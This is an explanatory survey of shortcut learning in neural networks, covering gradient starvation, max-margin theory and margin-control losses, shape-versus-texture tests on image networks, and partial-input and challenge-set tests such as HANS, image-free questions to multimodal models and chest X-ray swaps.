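Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proposed a mechanism by which learning one feature can prevent a network from learning others. It depends on the log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is the usual loss for classification. Suppose that the network's output f(x) is a single number whose sign gives the predicted class. The margin m = y f(x) is positive if the prediction is right, and it grows as the output moves further to the correct side. The loss and its slope are

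ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) and ℓ′(m) = −1/(1 + e^m)

The size of the slope determines how strongly an example affects the weights. It is 0.5 when the margin is 0. Once an easy feature has raised the margin to 5, the slope is about 0.007, some 75 times smaller. The example still contains the core feature, but now contributes almost nothing to learning that feature.

Pezeshki and colleagues showed this with points on a plane. At first, no straight line could separate the two classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a vertical line could just separate the classes. The network learned to use only the horizontal position, although its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Longer training and standard remedies against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

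"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens between two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled, meaning that the same examples contain both. The proof covers very wide networks and weak coupling.

Starvation can explain why networks ignore the photographs when the digits are always right, but it is less convincing when the shortcut has exceptions. If the shortcut points to the wrong class, the margin is negative and the slope is close to −1, so the example affects the weights at nearly full strength. We might expect the network to eventually learn the core feature from these exceptions.

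### When the core feature alone is enough

Puli and colleagues showed that this need not happen, using the linear model from the earlier overfitting example. Its input has d = 300 columns and the form x = [Bz, y, δ], where z is the shortcut, y is the label, B is 10, and δ is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The shortcut matched the label in about 90% of the 1,000 training examples but only about 10% of the test examples, and the model scored 100% in training and less than 40% in the test. Yet a model could bring the training loss as close to zero as desired using only the second column, which is the label itself. After 50,000 passes through the data, the training loss was around one billionth, so training had not stalled before reaching a good fit. Both features are linear, so they are equally simple by Shah and colleagues' measure, but they differ in amplification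 because B makes the shortcut ten times larger.

The log loss never quite reaches zero, so once a model classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making its weights larger. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the weights of a linear model then approach the direction of the max-margin solution. This solution is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. It is called max-margin because it also has the largest minimum margin among weights of the same size.

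The model therefore ends up with the rule that has the smallest sum of squared weights. Using the core feature alone takes a weight of 1, which adds 1 to the sum. The shortcut needs a weight of only 1/B to have the same effect, which adds 0.01 when B is 10. The shortcut is wrong on the exceptions, but the model can memorise those through their random noise. Whether it does so depends on how much memorising them adds to the sum.

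The trade-off appears in a small case with 20 exceptions, 300 noise dimensions and a shortcut amplified so strongly that it needs only a negligible weight. The calculation is approximate because it treats the noise vectors of different examples as orthogonal (at right angles) and ignores the effect of the noise weights on the ordinary examples, which are the majority.

Let s be the shortcut's contribution to the margin of an ordinary example, and c the contribution of the core feature. Ordinary examples need a margin of 1, so

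s + c = 1

On an exception, the shortcut counts against the right answer, and the two features contribute c − s. The noise has to supply the rest:

1 − (c − s) = 2s

Each noise vector has a squared length of about 300. The cheapest way to add 2s to the margin of one exception costs (2s)²/300. Because the vectors are orthogonal, the costs for the 20 exceptions simply add up to 20 × 4s²/300, or about 0.267s². The total cost is therefore

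c² + 0.267s² = (1 − s)² + 0.267s²

Setting the derivative to zero gives s = 1/1.267, which is about 0.79, and c is about 0.21.

| Rule | Shortcut's share of the margin | Core feature's share | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Shortcut only, with exceptions memorised | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Cheapest mixture | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The easiest rule fits all the training examples but would do badly on new exceptions, because their noise is different and the weights fitted to the training noise no longer help. For a new exception, the two features together contribute −0.58 to the rule's output, and the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.41. In this approximation, the rule would classify about 8% of new exceptions correctly, compared with 99% of new ordinary examples.

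More generally, the shortcut's share is 1/(1 + 4k/D) for k exceptions and D noise dimensions, because memorising gets easier as D grows and harder as k grows. The formula does not reproduce Puli and colleagues' experiment, which had about 100 exceptions. It gives the shortcut a share of only 0.43, but their model relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature. With that many exceptions, the effects the approximation leaves out are too large to ignore.

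Puli and colleagues proved the result without these simplifications. Their theorem says that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature, with a probability of at least 1 − 1/(3n) for n examples, under four conditions:

- n is large enough.
- Fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions.
- The number of dimensions d is at least a constant times k log(3n).
- The amplification B is more than a constant times √(d/k).

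The model therefore gets at most half of new exceptions right. The theorem can hold even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, so this kind of shortcut learning doesn't require excess parameters.

The result also fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks were relatively unbiased. Their inputs contained only the two features, so a linear network had no separate noise it could use to memorise the exceptions. They also used squared-error loss, which penalises margins that are too large as well as those that are too small.

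### Controlling the margin

If the preference for large margins causes the problem, a different loss might prevent it. A model that uses only the core feature in Puli and colleagues' data gives every example the same margin. They also proved that if there are more examples than dimensions, a linear model with exactly equal margins on all training examples must depend on the core feature alone. A shortcut alone can't produce equal margins, because it raises the margin on ordinary examples and lowers it on exceptions.

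They tested four "margin-control" losses, all of which discourage very large margins. One adds a penalty on the squared output:

ℓ = log(1 + e^(−y f(x))) + λ f(x)²

Pezeshki and colleagues had already introduced this penalty, which they called "spectral decoupling", to stop the learning of some features from hindering the learning of others. Another loss adds a penalty that grows more slowly, λ log(1 + f(x)²). The remaining two change the log loss itself so that it rises again once the margin passes a threshold.

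Puli and colleagues compared these losses with ordinary training on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, a collection of online comments that models classify as toxic or not. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. For margin control, it shows the range across the four losses. "With group labels" means the researchers chose the training settings using a validation set labelled with the shortcut feature.

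| Dataset | Ordinary training, with group labels | Margin control, with group labels | Ordinary training, without | Margin control, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

All four losses did better than ordinary training in every comparison, and they took no longer to run. But each figure is an average of only two runs, and even the best models misclassified at least 17% of the worst group. Tuning ordinary training can also provide some of the benefit. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Puli and colleagues suggest that high values of both settings keep margins from growing.

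The theory behind these losses covers fewer cases than the experiments. It assumes that a core feature determines the label exactly, which is not true for ambiguous comments or blurred photographs. The guarantee for equal margins also requires more examples than dimensions. A large network can give all its training examples equal margins in many ways, some of which may use the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. The networks in the experiments were this large, so their improvement is evidence for the method, but the proof does not guarantee it.

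Lim and colleagues object that large margins cannot be the only cause of shortcut learning. They proved that as the penalty λ in spectral decoupling grows, the decision boundary of a linear network approaches the one that squared-error loss would give. In their clustered data, that boundary still relies on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues' theorem assumes different data, so the two results are compatible. In their example, one column of the input equals the label, so squared-error loss would recover the core feature exactly. Lim and colleagues' clusters overlap slightly and contain no such column. Controlling margins can therefore be enough when a model can recover the core feature exactly, but the model may still rely on a shortcut when the core feature is noisy.

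## Tests that set visual cues against each other or remove them

In the experiments on availability and simplicity, researchers built the competing features into the data, so they knew what each one was and how well it predicted the label. In ordinary photographs, shape, texture and colour nearly always occur together, so experimenters have to alter the pictures to find out which of them a trained network uses. Different alterations have led to apparently contradictory conclusions about whether networks recognise objects by texture.

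### Cue conflict

A cue-conflict test combines evidence for two classes in one picture and records which class a network chooses. Baker, Lu and colleagues made an early version in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) by filling the silhouettes of objects with the textures of other objects. In the best-known version, from 2019, Geirhos and colleagues used neural style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine the shape of one class with the texture of a different one. Their hundreds of images included the cat with elephant skin, a bear made of aluminium cans and an aeroplane filled with clock faces. According to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, people labelled the pictures by shape almost every time, while four image networks tended to label them by texture. Geirhos and colleagues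 concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are biased towards texture.

Researchers usually summarise such a test with a shape-bias score. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, in *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations in Deep Neural Network Models*, give the formula:

shape bias = correct shape answers / (correct shape answers + correct texture answers)

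The score leaves out every picture that the network labels by neither shape nor texture. A network that labels 90 pictures out of 100 by shape and 10 by texture scores 90%. A network that labels 9 by shape, 1 by texture and the other 90 as something else also scores 90%, although it can hardly recognise anything in these pictures.

Two systems can have similar ratios even if one recognises shapes far more often than the other. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) describes 120,000 images of computer-modelled objects with substituted textures. When only the outer contour showed an object's shape, five top-performing networks classified 35% of the images by shape and 27% by texture, so texture accounted for 44% of the answers that matched either cue. People got 87% right when asked for the shape and 56% when asked for the texture.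 The same formula would give them a texture share of 39%, close to the networks' 44%, although they identified the shapes two and a half times as often. The comparison is rough because only the people received instructions. Still, the networks' main weakness in this test was that they often recognised neither cue, rather than that they always preferred texture.

### Objections to the 2019 test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the design of the 2019 test may have pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. Style transfer had copied the second object's colours and pieces of its contours as well as its texture, so a network could have answered "elephant" because of the elephant's colour or contours.

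The texture covered the background as well as the object. Convolutional networks combine evidence from all over a picture, so this strengthened the signal for the texture's class. It made texture a more available cue, much as enlarging the coloured circle made that cue more available in Hermann and colleagues' experiment.

Human participants answered by clicking icons that showed the silhouette of each class. Burgert and colleagues suspect that participants who were unsure looked for the icon that matched the shape in the picture.

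These faults cast doubt on the size of the gap between people and networks, but Burgert and colleagues did not repeat the test with the faults corrected, so we can't tell how much of the gap the faults explain. The icons alone probably can't account for the gap, because they should matter most when people are unsure, and people chose the shape almost every time.

Burgert and colleagues also object to the test's premise, because a network may choose the more conspicuous cue when two cues conflict but depend mostly on the other one in ordinary photographs, where they agree. To measure that dependence, we have to remove a cue and see how much accuracy the network loses.

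### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues did this with 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories. Besides the originals, they used four altered versions:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the nine patches. A wheel or a head could survive within a patch, but the arrangement of the parts was gone.
- To disrupt local shape, they shuffled the 36 patches of a 6 × 6 grid, which broke up many of the parts as well.
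- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine patterns but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to shades of grey.

Twenty participants each saw only one version of any photograph. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing. Participants then chose from a list of written category names, which avoided the problem with the icons, or pressed a button marked "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if the right category received a probability above 50%.

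The table shows the accuracy of people and some of the networks as a percentage of their accuracy on the original photographs. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network, and MobileNetV3 is a small one. CLIP is a transformer that learned from pictures paired with text.

| | Texture reduced | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
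| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5% | 94.9% | 64.7% | 96.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 76.1% | 79.5% | 21.7% | 85.9% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 83% with disrupted global shape, but only 28% with disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. With local shape disrupted, a ResNet-50 with newer training but the same design kept 62% of its accuracy, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%. Across all 12 networks in the study, the accuracy kept after local shape disruption ranged from 22% to 76%.

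The figures for texture and local shape are not fully comparable, because the alterations differed in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while shuffling 36 patches left all of the texture and 18% of the shape. A stronger texture filter might have reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy by more than a fifth, but stronger filters also damage shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that they could reduce each feature but not eliminate it.

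Even the mild texture filter affected the standard ResNet-50 far more than it did people, who lost only 2% of their accuracy. The network therefore seems to depend on texture more than people do, even if it depends more on local shape than on texture.

The newer networks keep more accuracy when shape is disrupted, which means that they depend less on shape, not that they use it better. A network that recognised objects only by texture would lose almost nothing when the patches were shuffled. The newer ResNet-50 did better under all four alterations, which suggests that it can recognise objects from whatever cues remain. Part of the gain may also come from familiarity with such alterations. Burgert and colleagues note that some training methods change pictures in ways that resemble the test, for example by blanking out a patch.

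### Leaving only the shape

Removing a cue shows whether a network needs it, but experimenters have to remove every other cue to find out whether it is enough by itself. When Burgert and colleagues disrupted global shape in photographs, people kept 96.5% of their accuracy. This shows that people do not need global shape when large parts, texture and colour remain, but they may still be able to recognise an object from its global shape alone.

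In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a study in *iScience* that tested people and more than 200 networks on altered images. The researchers changed global shape, internal parts and texture separately (Voss, *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, 2026). They used 240 images from 48 everyday categories (Südostschweiz, *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, 2026). Some of the altered pictures were black silhouettes with no internal detail. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, without a recognisable contour. A third type was filled with many small copies of objects, which kept their internal details but destroyed the usual overall outline.

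No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions. When recognition depended on the silhouette alone, the networks consistently did worse than people. Südostschweiz reports the direction of this gap but not its size, so we can't tell from it how close the best network came.

In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (2026), Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues compared how well 50 people and 1,038 networks recognized objects from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels. When the pictures showed only fragments of the outlines, most of the networks did far worse than people, although those trained on the largest datasets began to approach human accuracy. In 2018, Baker and colleagues disrupted the global shape of objects but preserved local features. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers changed the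 local contours instead, the networks could no longer classify the shapes accurately, but people had no difficulty. Baker and colleagues concluded that networks could use relations between nearby edges but had no access to the shape of the whole object.

A network trained on photographs may fail on silhouettes partly because they are unfamiliar. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) provide some evidence for this. They took a network trained on ImageNet, kept its other weights fixed and trained only its final layer on silhouettes from 70 classes. It then classified 92.9% of new silhouettes correctly. The fixed layers must therefore have extracted enough information to tell these outlines apart, although that information may have consisted of local curves and corners rather than the whole shape.

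Another way to test whether a network uses global shape is to keep the local patches the same. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses pairs of pictures that show different objects but are made of the same patches in different arrangements. A network can classify both correctly only if it uses the arrangement. The test also avoids forcing a choice between shape and texture, which the paper rejects as artificial.

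### How one network could produce all three results

A single network could classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, depend most on local shape in photographs and fail on silhouettes, so Burgert and colleagues' findings need not contradict the 2019 experiment. Suppose a network adds up the evidence for each class and recognises an object only if the total for its class is at least 3. In a normal photograph of a cat, texture contributes 2, local shape 3 and global shape 0.5. These numbers are invented, as are the table's assumptions about how much local shape survives.

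| Picture | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal photograph | 2 + 3 + 0.5 = 5.5 | Cat |
| Texture removed | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 | Cat |
| Global shape disrupted | 2 + 3 = 5 | Cat |
| Local and global shape disrupted | 2 | None |
| Silhouette that keeps a third of the local shape | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | None |
| Cat's shape with elephant texture, each animal keeping half its local shape | Elephant: 2 + 1.5 = 3.5; cat: 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 | Elephant |

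If the elephant texture had carried no contours and had left the cat's local shape intact, "cat" would have scored higher than "elephant", 3.5 to 2. A texture that adds contours or disrupts local shape can therefore reverse the result of a conflict test without any change in the network.

A preference for texture over shape when the two conflict suggests that a network may fail when texture is misleading or missing, but not that it ignores shape in photographs. A large drop in accuracy after a cue is removed shows that the network depends on that cue, but the cue may be a core feature. People recognise cats partly by their ears, for instance, and cars partly by their wheels. The standard ResNet-50's fall to 28% is still evidence against its rule because people recognised most of the same shuffled pictures. By the behavioural definition, the rule is a shortcut if the task includes such pictures,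 even though local shape is relevant to the task. Failure on silhouettes shows that a network's rule doesn't cover every kind of picture in which people can recognise an object, but it doesn't show which feature the network used instead.

These studies don't establish whether the cause lies in a network's design or in its training. Kayyam (2026) takes the strongest position on design in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, arguing that convolutional networks without feedback connections are fundamentally biased towards texture and that more data or altered training pictures will not fix this. Burgert and colleagues' two versions of ResNet-50 show that training can greatly change how much a network depends on a cue. But their test did not measure how well either version could use global shape alone, so Kayyam could still be right about that. The New York study doesn't separate the effects of design and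 training either, because its networks differed in both.

Training can make a large difference to some kinds of shape perception. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) report that networks trained on sequences of views and information about the observer's own movement matched human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception. This result is compatible with the failures on outlines, because perceiving an object's three-dimensional structure is a different task from naming its silhouette.

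### When texture belongs to the task

People also use texture to recognise some objects. *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* found that texture was the main feature that distinguished zebras from other four-legged animals, both for people and for the system the researchers built, while shape was the most important feature for boats. A network that recognises zebras by their stripes may therefore be using much the same evidence as a person.

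Making a network favour shape can also reduce its accuracy. Sawada and colleagues compared a standard network with one whose filters sampled more widely spaced points, which made it more sensitive to large-scale structure. They trained only the final layer of each network on several small image collections. The shape-biased network was more accurate than the standard one on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) but much less accurate on dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%).

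Sawada and colleagues attribute this loss to the importance of texture in the dog pictures. But the two networks scored almost the same on a collection of pure textures (46.8% and 46.6%), which makes that explanation less certain. Wider spacing may have caused the network to lose other fine details that distinguish breeds, such as the shape of an ear. Either way, the results are a reason not to treat a higher shape bias as an improvement in itself.

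The most useful cue also depends on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on aerial and satellite images and found that reducing texture substantially lowered the networks' accuracy. This makes sense for classes such as fields and residential areas, which have characteristic surface patterns but no fixed outline. On most of the medical image datasets they tested, removing colour greatly reduced accuracy.

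Colour can be a sign of disease in pictures of skin or stained tissue, but it can also vary with a laboratory's stain or camera. If one laboratory supplied most of the diseased samples, a network could learn to recognise that laboratory's colours, much as the pneumonia network learned to recognise hospitals. Removing the colour would lower the network's accuracy whether it relied on the laboratory's colours or on those caused by disease. To find out which it relied on, experimenters would have to change the laboratory's colours while leaving the signs of disease intact.

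## Tests that withhold the evidence or break the suspected cue

An altered photograph still contains some evidence of the object it shows, so a network that classifies the photograph correctly may be using that evidence. In a partial-input test, the experimenter removes a part of the input that is essential to the task. If a model still scores clearly above chance, the rest of the input must contain another clue to the answer.

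### Judging a sentence without its premise

A well-known example comes from natural-language inference, the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The hypothesis may follow from the premise (entailment), contradict it, or do neither (neutral). The question has no proper answer without the premise.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, a large inference dataset where always giving the most common answer scores 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it scored about 53%, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common answer.

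The clues came from the way people had written the sentences. Crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each answer. They often made the premise vaguer to get an entailed sentence, added a purpose to get a neutral one, and added a negation to get a contradiction. One premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men. The three hypotheses were, in the same order, that at least three people were there, that she was selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and that she was not taking money for them. The instructions may have encouraged these habits. Their example of an entailed sentence mentioned animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.

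*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also answer from the hypothesis alone when language models, rather than crowd workers, had written the data. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' writing shares some patterns.

A high score on partial input shows that a clue exists but, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out, not that a model given the full input uses it. Gururangan and colleagues looked for such use by dividing the test items into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had answered correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models relied heavily on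 the clues. But a model that used only the clues would have failed nearly all the hard items, so this one must have used the premise too. The hard items may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the clues.

A score at chance doesn't prove that the data contain no shortcut, because the clue may be spread over both sentences. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrated this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The table shows one such arrangement.

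| | Hypothesis word X | Hypothesis word Y | Hypothesis word Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise word A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise word B | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |
| Premise word C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |

Each code word appears equally often with all three answers, so a model that sees only one sentence has to guess, while a model that sees both can score 100% without understanding either.

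### Image questions without the image

Researchers now run the same test on multimodal models, which take images as well as text. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four such models the questions from six benchmarks without the images or videos, and did not tell them anything was missing. The models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. In more than 60% of cases in a separate test, models confidently described images they had not been given.

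The 70–80% figure includes correct guesses. MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, offers five answers per question, so random guessing scores about 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Subtracting the 20% from both scores lowers that share to 57%, which is still large for questions about images the model could not see.

The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. Benchmark designers often use such a prompt to find questions that models can answer without the image, so they may miss some.

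Benchmarks differ greatly in how well models can score without the images. On *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, commercial models averaged 51.5% with the images removed, about twice the chance level of 25.9%. On *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, Gemini-3-Flash fell from 45.2% with the images to 20.4% without them.

Asadi and colleagues also ran a modern version of the hypothesis-only experiment. They trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a collection of questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat every multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions must therefore contain strong clues to the answers. Multimodal models that never trained on ReXVQA may not have learned those clues, so we can't infer from this result how they reach their answers.

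One possible remedy is to discard questions whose text gives away the answer. Asadi and colleagues dropped every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed 77% of MicroVQA, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell to 15.4% on the remainder. But even if the text contained no clues, the procedure would remove 49% of five-choice questions, because at least one of three models guessing independently would be right that often. It also keeps questions whose text points to a wrong answer, which may explain why GPT-5.1 scored below chance on the remaining questions.

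Removing input can also change a model's default answer. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), two small models scored 21.9% on medical questions without images, below the 25% expected by chance, apparently because they defaulted to one answer position. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) found a similar effect in inference tasks after deleting all the nouns. Measured by raw accuracy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept only 22% of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI, but correcting for its tendency to favour one answer raised the figure to 49%. The corresponding figures were 56% for GPT-4o and 36% for Mistral Large 3. Some of this performance may be legitimate, since a sentence without nouns still has its verbs and negations.

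### Replacing the evidence instead of removing it

Experimenters can test whether a model uses the evidence by replacing it with evidence for a different answer. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) credits Srikanth and Rudinger with proposing such altered examples for inference models. If a new premise makes the hypothesis false and the model still answers "entailment", it has not used the premise properly.

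In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They kept each question but replaced the X-ray with another patient's. In one condition the correct answer stayed the same, and in the other it reversed. The table shows how many of a model's originally correct answers changed. Accuracy covers all 2,548 questions, while the swaps cover only those asking whether a finding was present.

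| Model | Accuracy | Changed, same right answer | Changed, opposite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

Both swaps are necessary because a model that guessed "yes" or "no" at random would change half its answers when the right answer changed, much like Gemma, but it would also change half of them when the right answer stayed the same. Gemma changed its answers far more often when the right answer changed than when it didn't, so it did use the image. Mistral changed its answers about equally often in both conditions. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" every time, even though it received every image.

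When an X-ray was replaced with one that called for the opposite answer, even the models that used the image repeated about half of the answers they had originally gotten right. Accuracy alone could not have revealed this. The text-only model beat two models that had the images. It also scored 91.8% on a set of questions in which the finding was always present, where answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%.

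Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. The three multimodal models that used the image then answered "no" whenever they gave an answer, so the only answers that stayed correct were those for which "no" was right. The swaps avoid this problem because the model always receives a real X-ray.

### HANS and the overlap rule

Researchers who suspect a particular shortcut can build a challenge set in which that shortcut gives the wrong answer, as cue-conflict pictures do for texture. Each item still contains all the evidence needed, so a model that uses the intended solution can answer every one.

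McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built such a set for natural-language inference and called it HANS. They suspected that models used a lexical overlap heuristic, answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. MultiNLI's training data seemed likely to teach this rule, because 2,158 examples supported it and only 261 contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, so a model could handle these by learning a separate rule about negation.

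One HANS item has the premise "The senators were helped by the managers" and the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers". Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, so the word-overlap heuristic gives "entailment". The right answer is "non-entailment" because the managers did the helping, so solving the item requires working out who helped whom.

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's test set but got every item of this type wrong. HANS also tests two narrower heuristics, and for each one it includes items on which the heuristic gives the right answer. The table shows BERT's accuracy, where chance is 50%.

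| Heuristic: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is... | Accuracy where the heuristic is right | Accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| made only of words from the premise | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | 99% | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | 98% | 16% |

The split between the two columns shows that BERT's errors follow the heuristics. Its average accuracy over all six cells is about 55%, which on its own could be mistaken for guessing. People also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they did not make the same kind of error. Crowd workers were right on 75% of the entailed items and 77% of the others, and linguists scored 97% overall.

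The finding about how BERT learns from MultiNLI still holds. *UNMASK* (2026) retrained a version of BERT in the ordinary way and measured 84.6% on MultiNLI but only 9.5% on the items where lexical overlap misleads. BERT is a 2018 model, though, so these scores don't show what current systems can do.

### Passing a challenge set by learning a new shortcut

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, and BERT scored 100% throughout HANS. To find out what it had learned, they repeated the training several times, each time leaving out a few of the 30 sentence types and testing BERT on the types they had left out.

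Some of the learning transferred. BERT scored 93% on one withheld type in which the hypothesis wrongly took its subject from a relative clause. But it failed completely on passive sentences such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails that the tourists supported the authors. BERT had got all of these right before the extra training. The new training data still included passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned to answer "non-entailment" for every passive premise. A perfect score after training on a challenge set may mean that the model has replaced one shortcut with another. Checking for this requires items unlike those in the new training data.

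Deleting the items that a shortcut solves can have the same effect. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing every contradiction containing the word "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral or entailed sentences, making it a clue to those answers instead.

### Contrast sets and current models

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a sample of correctly labeled examples within a small distance of an original test item. Some of these variants have a different right answer from the original. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets the original and every variant right.

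For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but if we swap "judge" and "actor" in the premise, the entailment no longer holds. A model that uses lexical overlap will answer "entailment" both times, so it gets half the items right but its consistency is zero, because it never gets both items in a pair right. Occasional mistakes also lower consistency. A model that is right on 90% of items, with independent errors, will get all the items right in only 59% of sets of five.

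The opposite kind of edit leaves the right answer unchanged and moves only the suspected cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* does this for models that read records of an AI agent's failed runs and judge where the error occurred. If a model changes its answer when only the cue has moved, the cue must be responsible. The study also measures accuracy, because a model may depend on the cue without choosing the wrong answer it points to.

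Current models still lose accuracy on some test sets designed to be difficult. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* includes results on ANLI, an inference dataset built by asking people to write items that would fool earlier models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 81.5% on MultiNLI to 71.4% on ANLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 74.2% to 57.7%, and Mistral Large 3's from 80.7% to 63.6%. These gaps are much smaller than BERT's on HANS, but they are harder to interpret because ANLI does not target a specific heuristic and its items may require more reasoning.

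The X-ray swaps of Lotfinia and colleagues resemble contrast pairs, although replacing an X-ray with another patient's changes more than a minimal edit would. When a swap reverses the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, a model that was right about the first X-ray must change its answer to be right about both. The three multimodal models that used the image did this for only 48–54% of the questions they had first answered correctly.

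### Looking for shortcuts that nobody suspected

A challenge set can expose only the shortcuts its designers thought of. For instance, HANS would not reveal that a model relied on the length of the hypothesis. *UNMASK* therefore searches automatically for features that might serve as shortcuts, including ones that combine both sentences, such as the ratio of their lengths. When researchers trained BERT to rely less on the features found, its accuracy on the misleading overlap items rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, compared with about 40% for simpler searches. The advantage is uncertain because the result varied by about 19 points between training runs and the researchers ran the simpler searches with only one random seed.

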